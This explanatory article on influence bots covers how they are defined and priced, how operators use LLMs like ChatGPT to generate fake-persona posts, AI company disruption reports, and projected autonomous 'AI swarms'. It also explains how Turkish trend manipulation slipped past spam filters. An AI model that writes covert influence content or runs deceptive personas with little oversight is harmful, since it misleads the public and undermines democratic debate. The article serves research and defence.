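# Influence Bots in Political Debate and in Attacks on Companies

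## What counts as an influence bot

An influence bot is an automated social media account that poses as a person to shift opinion on a topic. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) defines influence bots as “realistic, automated identities” that illicitly shape discussion on sites such as Twitter (now X) and Facebook, a definition that later reviews took up. The paper describes a four-week contest that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held in early 2015. Six teams searched the records of 7,038 Twitter accounts for 39 influence bots that argued for vaccination.

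Twitter had many other kinds of bots, so the teams needed a narrow definition. Subrahmanian and colleagues distinguish influence bots from spambots, which spread spam, and from "paybots", which earn money for their owners by trickery. A paybot might copy a tweet from CNN and replace the link with one to a site that pays the owner for traffic. The owner doesn't care whether readers change their opinions. After excluding these bots, the teams still had to find the ones that dealt with vaccination, and among those, the ones that supported it.

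### Four tests

The definition has four tests. Automation means software does some or all of the posting. Concealment means the operator hides the automation or who is behind the account. Coordination means several accounts act together under common direction. Intent to sway means the operator tries to change what people think about a topic or what they believe other people think. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) found much the same divisions in research on Twitter bots, which sorts accounts by disclosure, human involvement, coordination and purpose.

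Three of the tests are explicit in the 2016 wording. Coordination is only implied, though two of the leading teams relied on it because they expected one program to produce many similar bots. A single covert bot that pushes an opinion is still an influence bot, even if it isn't much of a campaign.

| Kind of account | Automation | Concealment | Coordination | Intent to sway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
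| News-posting bot | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no |
| Spam bot | Yes | Sometimes | Often | No |
| Paid human troll | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sock puppet | No | Yes | Yes, with its owner's other accounts | Usually |
| Half-automated account | Partly | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| AI swarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Automation alone is weak evidence that an account is an influence bot. Sun and colleagues studied 3,389 bots that Reddit users had identified and rated, and sorted them into 18 types. Many of these bots openly moderate discussions, fetch information or make jokes. The sample leans towards such bots because it includes only accounts with at least ten user votes, and covert bots may delete themselves before they collect that many. In *The Rise of Social Bots*, Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015) likewise count simple news feeds among the benign bots, but warn that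 such bots can do harm. After the Boston Marathon bombing, false accusations circulated widely on Twitter, mostly because bots retweeted posts without checking the facts. The people running those bots need not have wanted to persuade anyone, so a harmful news bot can still fail the test of intent.

Spam bots often fail on concealment too, because they send large numbers of nearly identical messages in a short time. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, observe that human readers see through them at once. Spam bots differ from influence bots in purpose, not subject matter. An account that posts links to a shop is spam, while fifty invented customers who complain about a rival shop are influence bots. Stieglitz and colleagues remarked that operators could easily use the technique to spread negative opinions about a product or brand.

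A paid human troll meets every criterion for an influence bot except automation. The best-known employer of such trolls is the Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg with links to the Russian government, which reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who posted under made-up profiles. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) complain that American and British journalists called these people “Russian trolls” and “Russian bots” interchangeably. They propose using “social bot” only for accounts that software runs and “sock puppet” for fake accounts that people, such as these trolls, run by hand. However, *Bots and Computational Propaganda* (2020), a handbook chapter, gives “sock puppets” as another name for automated political accounts.

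Half-automated accounts, which researchers call cyborgs, are the hardest to classify. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether a person who schedules tweets through an ordinary tool such as Tweetdeck is a cyborg, and whether a BBC account that posts automatically under occasional supervision is a bot. No one has set a threshold for how much automation makes an account a bot. *Exploring social bots* (2024) adopts a definition in which a bot is an account that is “automated enough” to post or interact, but this does not specify how much is enough. *Social Bots* (2017) covers partly human-steered accounts as well as fully automated ones. This wider definition seems better, because otherwise an operator could avoid the label by typing an occasional reply.

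In the 2017 British general election, volunteers handed over their real profiles for automated political messaging. The names on these accounts were genuine and the volunteers agreed with the messages, but a friend who received one would probably have assumed that the volunteer wrote it. Whether this counts as concealment depends on whether the term means hiding who is behind an account or hiding that its messages are automated.

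An AI swarm meets every test for an influence bot. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for groups of malicious AI agents that work together and imitate human social behavior. Large language models, the AI systems that generate text and hold conversations, can write the replies that troll farms needed staff for. Asking whether a person or a program typed a given message is therefore much less useful for swarms, but the other three tests are unchanged.

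### Two ways to sort bots

Stieglitz and colleagues reviewed 103 papers on social media bots and classified the bots by intent (malicious, neutral or benign) and by how closely they imitate human behaviour. They classify influence bots as malicious with high imitation, along with bots that fake grassroots support, and spam bots and paybots as malicious with little imitation. They classify customer-service chat bots as benign with high imitation, and news bots as benign with little imitation.

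The grid is handy, but sorting bots along its first axis requires a moral judgment. More than half of the papers in the review used the word "malicious". Gorwa and Guilbeault avoid that judgment by asking three separate questions: how the technology works, what it can do, and how people use it. They think policy goes wrong when it confuses these questions. Their example is ImpostorBuster, a Twitter bot built to combat antisemitism. Twitter removed it, apparently for exceeding some technical limit and without regard to its purpose, and left up the hateful accounts it was fighting.

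Neither scheme makes coordination a heading of its own, and that is the gap that platforms and many researchers have since tried to fill.

### From software to deception

Astroturfing, named after the artificial grass, means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support or anger from ordinary people. An organiser can use bots or hire people on gig-work sites to like, share and comment for small sums. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that these "clickworkers" behave enough like ordinary users to get past spam filters and bot detectors. A rule against bots would not cover them, although they deceive the audience in the same way.

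According to Ferrara and colleagues, bots deceive people about how many others support a message. They argue that lies and rumours are older than bots and that algorithms cannot determine what is true. The new problem is that bots can give a false impression that a piece of information is popular and endorsed by many people, whether or not it is accurate. The accounts can therefore be deceptive even if their posts are true.

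Facebook built its rules on a similar idea. Gleicher (2018), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained “coordinated inauthentic behavior” and how it differs from “fake news”. EU DisinfoLab (2021), a European group that studies disinformation, quotes his definition, which covers pages or people that cooperate to “mislead others about who they are or what they are doing”. The definition requires neither automation nor false content. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines inauthentic activity by the intention to deceive an audience, so an operator who posts only true statements can still meet the definition.

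The practical case for this shift is strong. The new test covers troll farms, which a test of automation misses, and excludes weather bots. It also means that platforms don't have to rule on whether a political claim is true. An earlier version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy counted an operation as coordinated inauthentic behaviour only if its primary aim was to manipulate public debate. The current version drops that condition. It requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or to look authentic. This definition applies equally to fake customers who attack a company and to fake voters.

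The legal scholar evelyn douek doubts that "coordinated inauthentic behavior" is a clear enough concept to rely on. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020) contains her main objection: “Coordination and authenticity are not binary states but matters of degree.” She argues that almost everyone who posts is trying to game the algorithms a little, and that all sorts of people will exploit the ambiguity. She is right about coordination, since a union or fan club that sends its members a script and a time to post is also coordinating. Deception about identity is easier to define, because forty angry customers either exist or don't, and a platform with access to login records has some chance of finding out. Cases in between are harder, such as real supporters who post a sponsor's words under their own names.

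### Two bots with a case to make

The bots in the DARPA data came from an earlier competition, in autumn 2014, in which teams used Twitter bots to counter misinformation from anti-vaccine activists, a cause most doctors would support. Some of the accounts used an infiltration strategy, posting anti-vaccination tweets to gain acceptance among the people they hoped to reach and later switching sides.

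These accounts pass all four tests, and Subrahmanian and colleagues call them influence bots. Stieglitz and colleagues' grid classifies influence bots as malicious, which doesn't fit these accounts because whoever ran them meant well. A workable definition therefore can't require malice. The pretence must be what makes the conduct illicit, whether or not one thinks a good cause excuses it.

Francesca Lawson and Ali Fensome created the Gender Pay Gap Bot, @PayGapApp, in March 2021. It uses data from a British government website where employers with 250 or more staff must report the difference between men's and women's median hourly pay. On International Women's Day in 2022, the bot quoted corporate tweets that used the day's hashtag and added the company's own figure, Fortune (2022) reported. The wording was the same each time except for the company's numbers. The account openly warned employers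 what would happen if they tweeted about the day, and according to International Business Times, many deleted their tweets soon after the bot quoted them.

This bot is automated, and its makers clearly want to sway opinion about the companies. But it is not an influence bot, even though the companies may feel attacked, because it conceals nothing and is a single account that doesn't pose as many people.

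In March 2023, communication researchers tested whether the openness changes how people react, in an experiment with 600 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw a mock Twitter feed. For two of the three groups, it included a tweet in which the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble celebrated its support for equality, along with a reply stating that the company paid women 21% less than men. The reply was identical for both groups, but one group saw it posted by the Gender Pay Gap Bot and the other by an ordinary user named Taylor Jacobsen. The third group saw only unrelated tweets.

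The bot and the human critic were about equally effective. On a seven-point scale, average anger at the company was 1.77 among participants who saw no criticism, 2.88 among those who saw the bot's and 2.76 among those who saw the human's. Both critics also made the company seem more hypocritical and less credible, and the small differences between bot and human were not statistically significant. Neither critic significantly raised people's intention to boycott overall.

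The comparison with the third group is loose because those participants saw neither the criticism nor the company's boast. The comparison between bot and human is tighter, but only 27.4% of the people who saw the bot's reply could say afterwards that it came from a bot. The experiment therefore can't show much about how people weigh criticism that they know to be automated, though it does show that someone scrolling past may barely notice a label. The concealment test is about what the operator does, so a bot with an honest label conceals nothing in this sense, even if most readers never notice it.

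### What a count of bots counts

Suppose a firm employs ten people who each run twenty fake accounts by hand, and also runs fifty bots that pose as people and repost what the staff write. A separate, labelled bot posts news on the same platform. This example contains 51 automated accounts, 250 fake accounts and 50 influence bots, but an investigator of coordinated inauthentic behaviour would report a single network.

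Published figures differ in just this way, quite apart from errors in detection:

- The security firm Incapsula, which sold protection against unwanted automated traffic, attributed about half of all online traffic to bots in 2015. Gorwa and Guilbeault looked into figures of this kind and found that the “bots” were largely crawlers and similar programs, which index and copy web pages and never talk to anyone.
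- Subrahmanian and colleagues took from one of Twitter's own financial filings a figure of about 8.5% of users. They present it as a count of all bots, only some of which try to influence anybody.
- Facebook told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that an estimated 3–4% of its accounts were “fake”, a category that can include accounts with a human operator. Both platforms had advertisers to reassure.
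- Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, attribute 20% of social media chatter about global events to bots. That is a share of the talk on particular subjects, not of a platform's membership.

These numbers are not interchangeable, and none is a count of influence bots. The label also has political uses. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that some governments had begun to dismiss dissidents as “bots” or “trolls”, and that Vietnam's government had pressed Facebook to remove “false accounts” that criticised it.

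## How fake accounts are obtained, run and made to talk

Creating a fake account on a large platform usually requires passing a phone check. The platform texts a code to a number and the new user types it in, which is supposed to confirm that a person is signing up. Some businesses hold thousands of SIM cards, physical or virtual, and sell the codes that arrive on them. Others sell finished accounts, or the likes, comments and followers that such accounts produce, so a campaign can buy fake likes without owning a fake account.

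### What a phone code costs

The broadest price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what vendors charge for verification codes on more than 500 platforms in every country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) explains that the researchers found 17 vendors, concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic, and calculate the index from four of them at a time, with the rest in reserve. They collect each vendor's advertised prices and listed stock. In December 2025, *Science* published their analysis of the twelve months to July 2025.

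Over that year, the average code cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Prices also varied by platform, with global averages of about $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

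These are advertised prices, and not every code works. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. If a buyer has to pay for failures, each working account from the worse provider costs nearly five times the list price. Much of the difference comes from the type of SIM, since many platforms can now recognise virtual numbers.

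The team also looked at prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the team found no link between prices and elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the difference to the visible phone numbers tied to Telegram and WhatsApp accounts, which mean that someone posing as a local voter needs a local number. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing.

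That explanation fits the pattern well, but the researchers did not see who bought the codes, and scammers or legitimate campaigns that wanted extra numbers could push up prices in the same way. The index may also miss the most serious buyers. One of its authors, Anton Dek, notes that states often rely on their own closed infrastructure.

### From a code to an account

The phone code was long the main cost of a new account. *Identity Amortization* (2026), a paper on the economics of fake identities, uses older published prices of $140 per thousand phone codes, $5 per thousand email accounts and $0.70 for people to solve a thousand of the puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups. At those prices, an account costs 14.57 cents, and the phone code is 96% of that.

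That calculation assumes one number per account, which is often wrong. In the same data, 58% of abusive accounts belonged to groups of at least five that shared a number. If a SIM card costs 14 cents and serves five accounts, the phone cost is less than 3 cents per account. Multiplying the price of a code by the size of a botnet can therefore overstate what the operator paid.

Some phone numbers are free or disposable. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of services that offer disposable numbers, found one-time codes in nearly 80% of the messages the numbers received. Messages connected with fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018, when they had last been measured, to millions.

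Other buyers pay people to open accounts by hand. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace on which AI agents can hire people for small jobs. Eight of the advertised jobs were for supplying accounts in bulk. One offered $12 to $15 for each American email account with a linked phone line, and 87 people applied. This price is around 50 times the average for an American verification code, but the buyer gets a real person to register the account. Another job offered up to 500 people $1 each to follow a social media account.

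Finished accounts can cost even less. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Riga, compared three markets in 2025 and found average prices of about 1 euro cent for an Instagram or X account, 7 to 9 cents for TikTok, YouTube or Facebook and 72 cents for the Russian network VKontakte. An Instagram account was therefore cheaper than the average Instagram code in the Cambridge index. Likely reasons include shared phone numbers and the poor quality of accounts sold in bulk.

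### What €252 bought

Most customers buy engagement rather than accounts. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal channels on the messaging service Telegram, found 68 channels that advertised fake likes, follows and comments. The researchers read 680 of the posts by hand, and a classifier then identified 3,342 in total, covering 57 platforms. Thirty-nine of the channels posted pictures as proof that the service worked, though the sellers could presumably have faked them.

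The Riga centre has bought fake engagement in most years since 2019 to see whether platforms notice. Its work is studying hostile influence, so it has some interest in finding the problem serious. But unlike nearly everyone else who publishes figures on fake accounts, it knows which engagement is fake, because it placed the orders.

Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, describe the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The team registered 28 fake accounts, published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and ordered engagement from ten providers. They received 99,045 units of engagement (17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views) and traced them to 30,011 accounts, an average of about three per account.

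This engagement cost somewhere between €2 and €2.60 per thousand units, but the exact figure is unclear. The body of the NATO report gives a total of €252, or about a quarter of a cent per unit. The summary instead gives €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, which the body prices at €130 and €121. Those two add up to €251, so one of the attributions is probably a mistake. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which traced the payments, counted ten cryptocurrency transfers worth about $230, or roughly €200. If those transfers paid for the ordinary engagement, it cost a fifth of a cent per unit.

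An average like this hides large price differences between products. On X, €10 bought 156,000 views. The comments in the advertising test cost about 0.7 cents each, more than a hundred times as much as a view.

In the 2019 round, NATO StratCom COE paid €300 for 54,380 comments, likes, views and followers, or about 0.55 cents each. By 2025 the cost per unit had at least halved, even though comments, one of the more expensive items, had grown from about 6% of the order to 18%. The comparison is loose because the centre used different providers and more platforms in 2025.

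In the advertising test, the team bought fake accounts that were already set up to run ads. For €130, the ads drew 206,234 views and 200 likes. These views came from the platforms showing the ads, not from purchased bots, so many of the viewers were presumably real people. The team spent €121 on 17,442 fake comments under the ads. Within three days, Instagram had carried more than three times the number of comments ordered, while Facebook had let through less than 1% and TikTok none.

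### How much of it the platforms removed

The team checked the engagement after four weeks and the accounts after five.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Purchased engagement still online |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70.35% |
| X | 82% | 43.41% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56.20% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79.40% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84.03% |
| TikTok | 4% | 83.13% (text) or 68.13% (table) |

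According to the summary, X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions, but the body gives 82% for accounts. The researchers must have used 82%, because their overall average of 50.4% only works out with that figure. "Half" roughly fits the engagement on X, of which 57% had disappeared.

The NATO report gives two figures for the share of fake engagement that survived on TikTok, 68.13% and 83.13%, one in its text and the other in a table. The higher figure is probably correct, because the text ranks TikTok with Instagram, behind Facebook and VKontakte, and that ranking makes sense only at 83.13%. The report doesn't resolve the discrepancy, but even by the lower figure, about two thirds of the fake engagement survived.

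The 50.4% is an average of seven platform percentages, so it doesn't mean that platforms caught half of the 30,011 accounts. It is still a large improvement on the 13% in 2024. Deleting an account doesn't necessarily delete its activity, though. VKontakte removed nearly all the bots but left most of their likes and comments. Readers see the engagement, so the second column matters more to a buyer.

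Reporting accounts helped little. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts that were still online, no platform removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok cleaned up the manipulated posts that the team sent it but left similar activity on other posts.

### Who the customers are

In 2019 NATO StratCom COE looked at what else the accounts it had hired were doing and estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement served commercial purposes. The accounts had also worked for 721 political pages and 52 official government pages, including those of two presidents.

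The estimate is an assessment rather than a count of orders, it is seven years old, and it covers only accounts that 16 European and Russian providers happened to supply. The 2025 round gave a similar result, as most of what the hired bots amplified was cryptocurrency scams and product promotions. But the commercial and political trades use some of the same accounts. As many as four in five of the Facebook accounts in the 2019 round had engaged with political content to some extent.

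In 2025 the researchers also saw bots on four platforms promote content that praised China's military strength. Somebody may have paid for this, or the bots may follow and repost popular pages to look like ordinary users. The researchers can't tell which from the experiment.

One provider, apparently in Russia, received about $265,000 at one wallet address between September 2023 and October 2025. At a quarter of a cent per unit, that would pay for roughly 90 million likes, views and comments. The true turnover could be much higher, because a provider can open new addresses at will and the investigators could trace only four of their ten payments to the end.

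### From copied messages to generated text

Fake accounts need text to post and comment, though not to like or view. In older botnets, one person wrote a message and hundreds of accounts posted it, sometimes with small changes. This takes little work, but it leaves duplicate text that platforms and researchers can search for. With large language models, an operator can avoid the duplicates with little extra work by having every account say the same thing in different words. The accounts can also answer people who reply.

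An early real-world example is the botnet fox8, described in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023). Its operator carelessly let the bots post ChatGPT's refusals of improper requests, which often began with a stock phrase identifying it as an AI language model. The researchers searched Twitter for that phrase between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most came from people sharing ChatGPT's answers, but while checking a sample by hand, the researchers noticed that some bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites. A search for those links produced 1,140 accounts.

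The accounts used stolen selfies, and their descriptions mentioned cryptocurrency. Most were over seven years old, which would fit the operator having bought aged accounts, though the researchers didn't establish where they came from. On average, about a quarter of an account's tweets were original posts, and the rest were split about evenly between replies and reposts. The bots followed one another in a dense and suspiciously regular pattern. They were more than ten times as likely to reply to each other as accounts in a comparison group that had mentioned AI.

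Yang and Menczer collected 1,205 self-revealing tweets, 81% of which were refusals to write harmful or abusive content. They note that harmless requests don't trigger refusals, so this doesn't mean that most of the botnet's output was abusive. They also can't be sure that ChatGPT wrote everything the accounts posted.

The fox8 accounts mainly pushed cryptocurrency and the three websites, which copied their articles from real news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. By the definitions used for influence bots, fox8 looks more like a spam network with better-written posts, but it is an example of the method in use outside a laboratory. Its audience was probably small, since the accounts had an average of 74 followers, many of them other fox8 bots.

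A year later, in July 2024, American authorities acted against a state operation that used the same kind of tool, seizing two internet domains and searching 968 accounts on X. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), the Russian state broadcaster RT had developed the system and Russia's Federal Security Service ran it. The operators used AI to invent profiles, many of them of supposed Americans, and posted messages supporting Russian government aims. X suspended the remaining accounts. The department's figures don't show how many people read the posts.

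Refusals by AI models seem to have slowed operators down without stopping them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it, as part of a programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own computers.

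An operator needs only one model that will produce misinformation, and models differ widely in how often they refuse. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, sent adversarial prompts to eight models and counted how often each one produced misinformation. The rate ranged from 5.75% for Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet to 80% for an open model with its safety training deliberately removed.

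Some operators still copy existing text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute with a website full of apparent scholarship. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT for the social media posts that advertised the site.

### What the AI companies found, and how far it reached

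AI companies are now among the main public sources on such operations, because they can read what an operator types into their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. The broadcaster WDBO counted nine influence cases in it, from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions.

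Both companies grade reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. In category 2, content appears on several platforms but stays within the operation's own accounts. In category 3, it has reached several communities on several platforms, and in category 4, mainstream media have carried it.

| Operation | Source | What it ran | Reach |
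|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency that sold political content to various clients | Anthropic | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Little visible engagement with 8,913 articles; category 2 |
| Turkish-built election platform aimed at Malaysia | Anthropic | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | No sign of spread to real communities; category 2 |
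| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Radio scripts, Telegram posts and articles | Daily FM broadcasts; category 4 |
| Campaign about a Russian spiritual leader's legal case in Argentina | OpenAI | Facebook Pages posing as news outlets, and commenting accounts | A few hundred followers per Page, but some articles on regional news sites; low category 4 |
| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | OpenAI | Facebook Pages, and articles by an apparently invented academic | One Page with about 3,000 followers, but articles on real news sites; low category 4 |
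| Comments for a Russian Telegram network | OpenAI | Batches of posts for X and Telegram accounts | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch; high category 3 |
| Fake research institute | OpenAI | Website, social media accounts and Telegram channels | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers; low category 3 |

The operations with the most fake accounts did not reach the most people. The Malaysian platform ran about a thousand accounts, but their posts did not visibly spread, while the Central African operation reached a national audience through a radio station. Investigators at the All Eyes On Wagner project found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017. The operation's Russian operator hid the origin of the material behind local staff and contracts. Anthropic says that most of the content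 it found attracted little or no authentic engagement and that state media provided the widest reach.

A user connected with the Russian Telegram network asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the size of the account mattered more than the use of AI. This is hard to dispute, because all the text came from the same prompt, which makes the batch close to a controlled test. However, the follower and view counts come from X, and both followers and views can be bought.

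Other figures come from the operators, who have reasons to exaggerate. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views for one senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify them. The same platform received a request for a million artificial views in support of the sitting prime minister, so high numbers might only reflect the artificial views it sold.

Earlier and smaller disclosures are harder to compare. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that one commercial operation used Claude to reach tens of thousands of authentic accounts in many countries, though reaching an account is a weaker measure than influencing its owner. The article also reports that Meta linked 510 Facebook and 32 Instagram accounts to one Israeli firm in 2024. Meta also gave OpenAI the tip for its investigation in Africa and banned the Pages involved.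 The operator there had also used Google's Gemini, and operators commonly spread work across several models.

AI companies benefit from reporting that they disrupted an operation with few readers, because it makes them look vigilant and the outcome look harmless. They also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The companies catch some operations before launch, so the low reach of those operations is partly a result of the intervention. The low figures can still be correct, but they cover only the operations that were caught.

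### Five properties of an AI swarm

In *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues defined a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

1. keeps persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinates towards shared goals while varying its tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses;
4. works with minimal human oversight;
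5. can operate across platforms.

Investigators have already seen some of these properties. Working across platforms is routine. Fake personas that last for months are common, although a profile with a stolen photo and a biography is much simpler than an agent that remembers its past arguments. The French agency's network deliberately varied its content and rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Its coordination was crude, though. In September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

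In a test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran fake accounts with minimal oversight. Their system took prompts from a spreadsheet, had GPT-4o write the posts, added pictures and videos, and published everything without further human help. It didn't hold conversations or learn from responses to its posts.

Real-time adaptation has the least evidence. The closest comes from Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection and contributed an analysis to the NATO report. Cyabra says newer fake accounts have moved from posting on their own pages to leaving relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers. It examined 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 and classed 22% as inauthentic. The classification relies on Cyabra's own system, and relevant comments don't prove that the software behind them adjusts its strategy.

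Many fears about swarms are still projections. Schroeder and colleagues write that one operator could run thousands of personas, that swarms may test millions of message variants and spread the most successful ones, and that they could map social networks to find vulnerable communities. They say the resulting harms to democracy would depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. It described four levels of autonomy. At the first, people use AI to write, translate or vary messages, and at the second, they direct networks of AI-assisted personas. At the third, groups of agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth, swarms revise their own intermediate goals.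 The operations that OpenAI and Anthropic described fit the first two levels.

The seven-day health campaign in *Beyond Spam Bots*, which may seem to contradict this, is better read as a scenario than as an observed swarm. In the story, an autonomous system reaches over 85,000 users and raises searches for heart supplements by 35%. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia introduce it as an illustration of how the components fit together, and they don't identify real posts or explain how anyone measured the searches.

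The technology may be within reach despite the lack of sightings. Researchers have produced political messages in the voices of invented personas with small models on ordinary computers, and an operator who does the same leaves no records for OpenAI or Anthropic to find. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come before autonomous ones, with AI drafting and translating while people supply local knowledge, established accounts and judgement.

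## How a few accounts make a view look popular

Most fake accounts, like those in the fox8 network, have few real followers. An operator who wants a large audience therefore has to reach it through a platform's ranking system, a popular account or the press. The usual method is amplification, in which the accounts like, repost, reply to or repeat a message so that more people see it or a ranking algorithm promotes it.

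### From first likes to news coverage

A campaign usually begins with one operator's accounts liking or reposting the same message within a few minutes, at a fraction of a cent per action. Ranking systems favour recent activity, so a hundred likes in five minutes can raise a message higher than several hundred spread over a month.

If the fake accounts create a large enough burst of activity around a message, the platform moves the message up people's feeds or puts its keyword on a list of trending topics. People who follow none of the fake accounts then see it.

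The accounts can also reply under posts by politicians, journalists and celebrities, whose followers read the replies. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* that software can identify influential accounts by their public follower counts. On X, according to Musulan and colleagues, users who pay for a blue tick get priority exposure and can earn a share of the revenue from advertisements in their replies, whether or not their posts are true.

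Then real users pick up the message. Some agree and repost it, while others post angry replies, which also count in a system that counts replies. The operator can then stop, because real people are now spreading the message. In the last step, a politician adopts the slogan or a journalist reports that people online are saying it, and it reaches people who may never use the platform.

There is some evidence that bots lead people to share articles. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, used Twitter data to compare how often likely bots and likely humans shared the same articles. Human tweets increased more than proportionally with bot tweets for articles from low-credibility sources, but only proportionally for fact-checking articles. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that bots amplify low-credibility articles. But an article that is catching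 on anyway would attract both bots and people, so the pattern doesn't show which group drew in the other.

### Two per cent of accounts

Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts. Twenty are bots that post 20 times a day, and the other 980 belong to people who post once a day. The bots are 2% of the accounts, but they write 400 of the day's 1,380 posts, or 29%.

Neither figure measures the bots' share of what people read, which depends on how many readers each post gets. The bots' share of one debate can also be far higher than either figure if they post about nothing else. The table shows some possibilities.

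| What is counted | Bots' part | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Posts | 400 of 1,380 | 29% |
| Posts on one topic, if 98 people post about it and the bots post about nothing else | 400 of 498 | 80% |
| Views, if a bot's post gets 5 and a person's gets 50 | 2,000 of 51,000 | 4% |
| Views, if ranking raises a bot's post to 200 | 80,000 of 129,000 | 62% |

The same 20 bots account for anything from 2% to 80% of a debate, depending on what is counted. Bots can write a large share of the posts and still have almost no readers, for example if they mostly follow each other. Their share of posts can also understate the problem if the platform promotes what they write.

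A few people may see most of the material, which averages over all readers don't show. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, and they take this as a sign that botnets run by hand were limited.

Repetition by a few accounts is also easy to spot. Anyone who counted names in the debate above would find 20 bots among 118 participants, which is 17%, not 80%. An operator who wanted the bots to look like a crowd would do better with 400 accounts that each post once. This is one reason it matters that accounts are cheap and that language models can give each one its own wording.

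### Fake trends in Turkey

The early steps are hard to observe because platforms don't publish how they rank posts and operators don't publish their methods. Twitter's list of trending topics in Turkey is an exception. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* that operators had been manipulating the list since 2015 with a method that left a recognisable pattern.

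In an attack, many accounts under one controller post a chosen keyword at about the same moment. Each account surrounds the keyword with random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", which gets the posts past the spam filters. The accounts delete the posts a few minutes later. Twitter refreshed its list of trends every five minutes but did not check whether the posts still existed, so the keyword stayed on the list. In 71% of the 1,650 cases that the researchers could time, the accounts had deleted every post before the keyword appeared on the list.

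Deleting the tweets also helps the client commercially, because anyone who clicks on the new trend finds an empty page that the client can be the first to fill. Deletion hides the activity from the owners of hijacked accounts as well. To learn how the hijacking worked, the researchers opened an account and signed it up for a free-follower scheme that they suspected of stealing passwords. Over the next six months, the operators used the account to post and delete 563 tweets.

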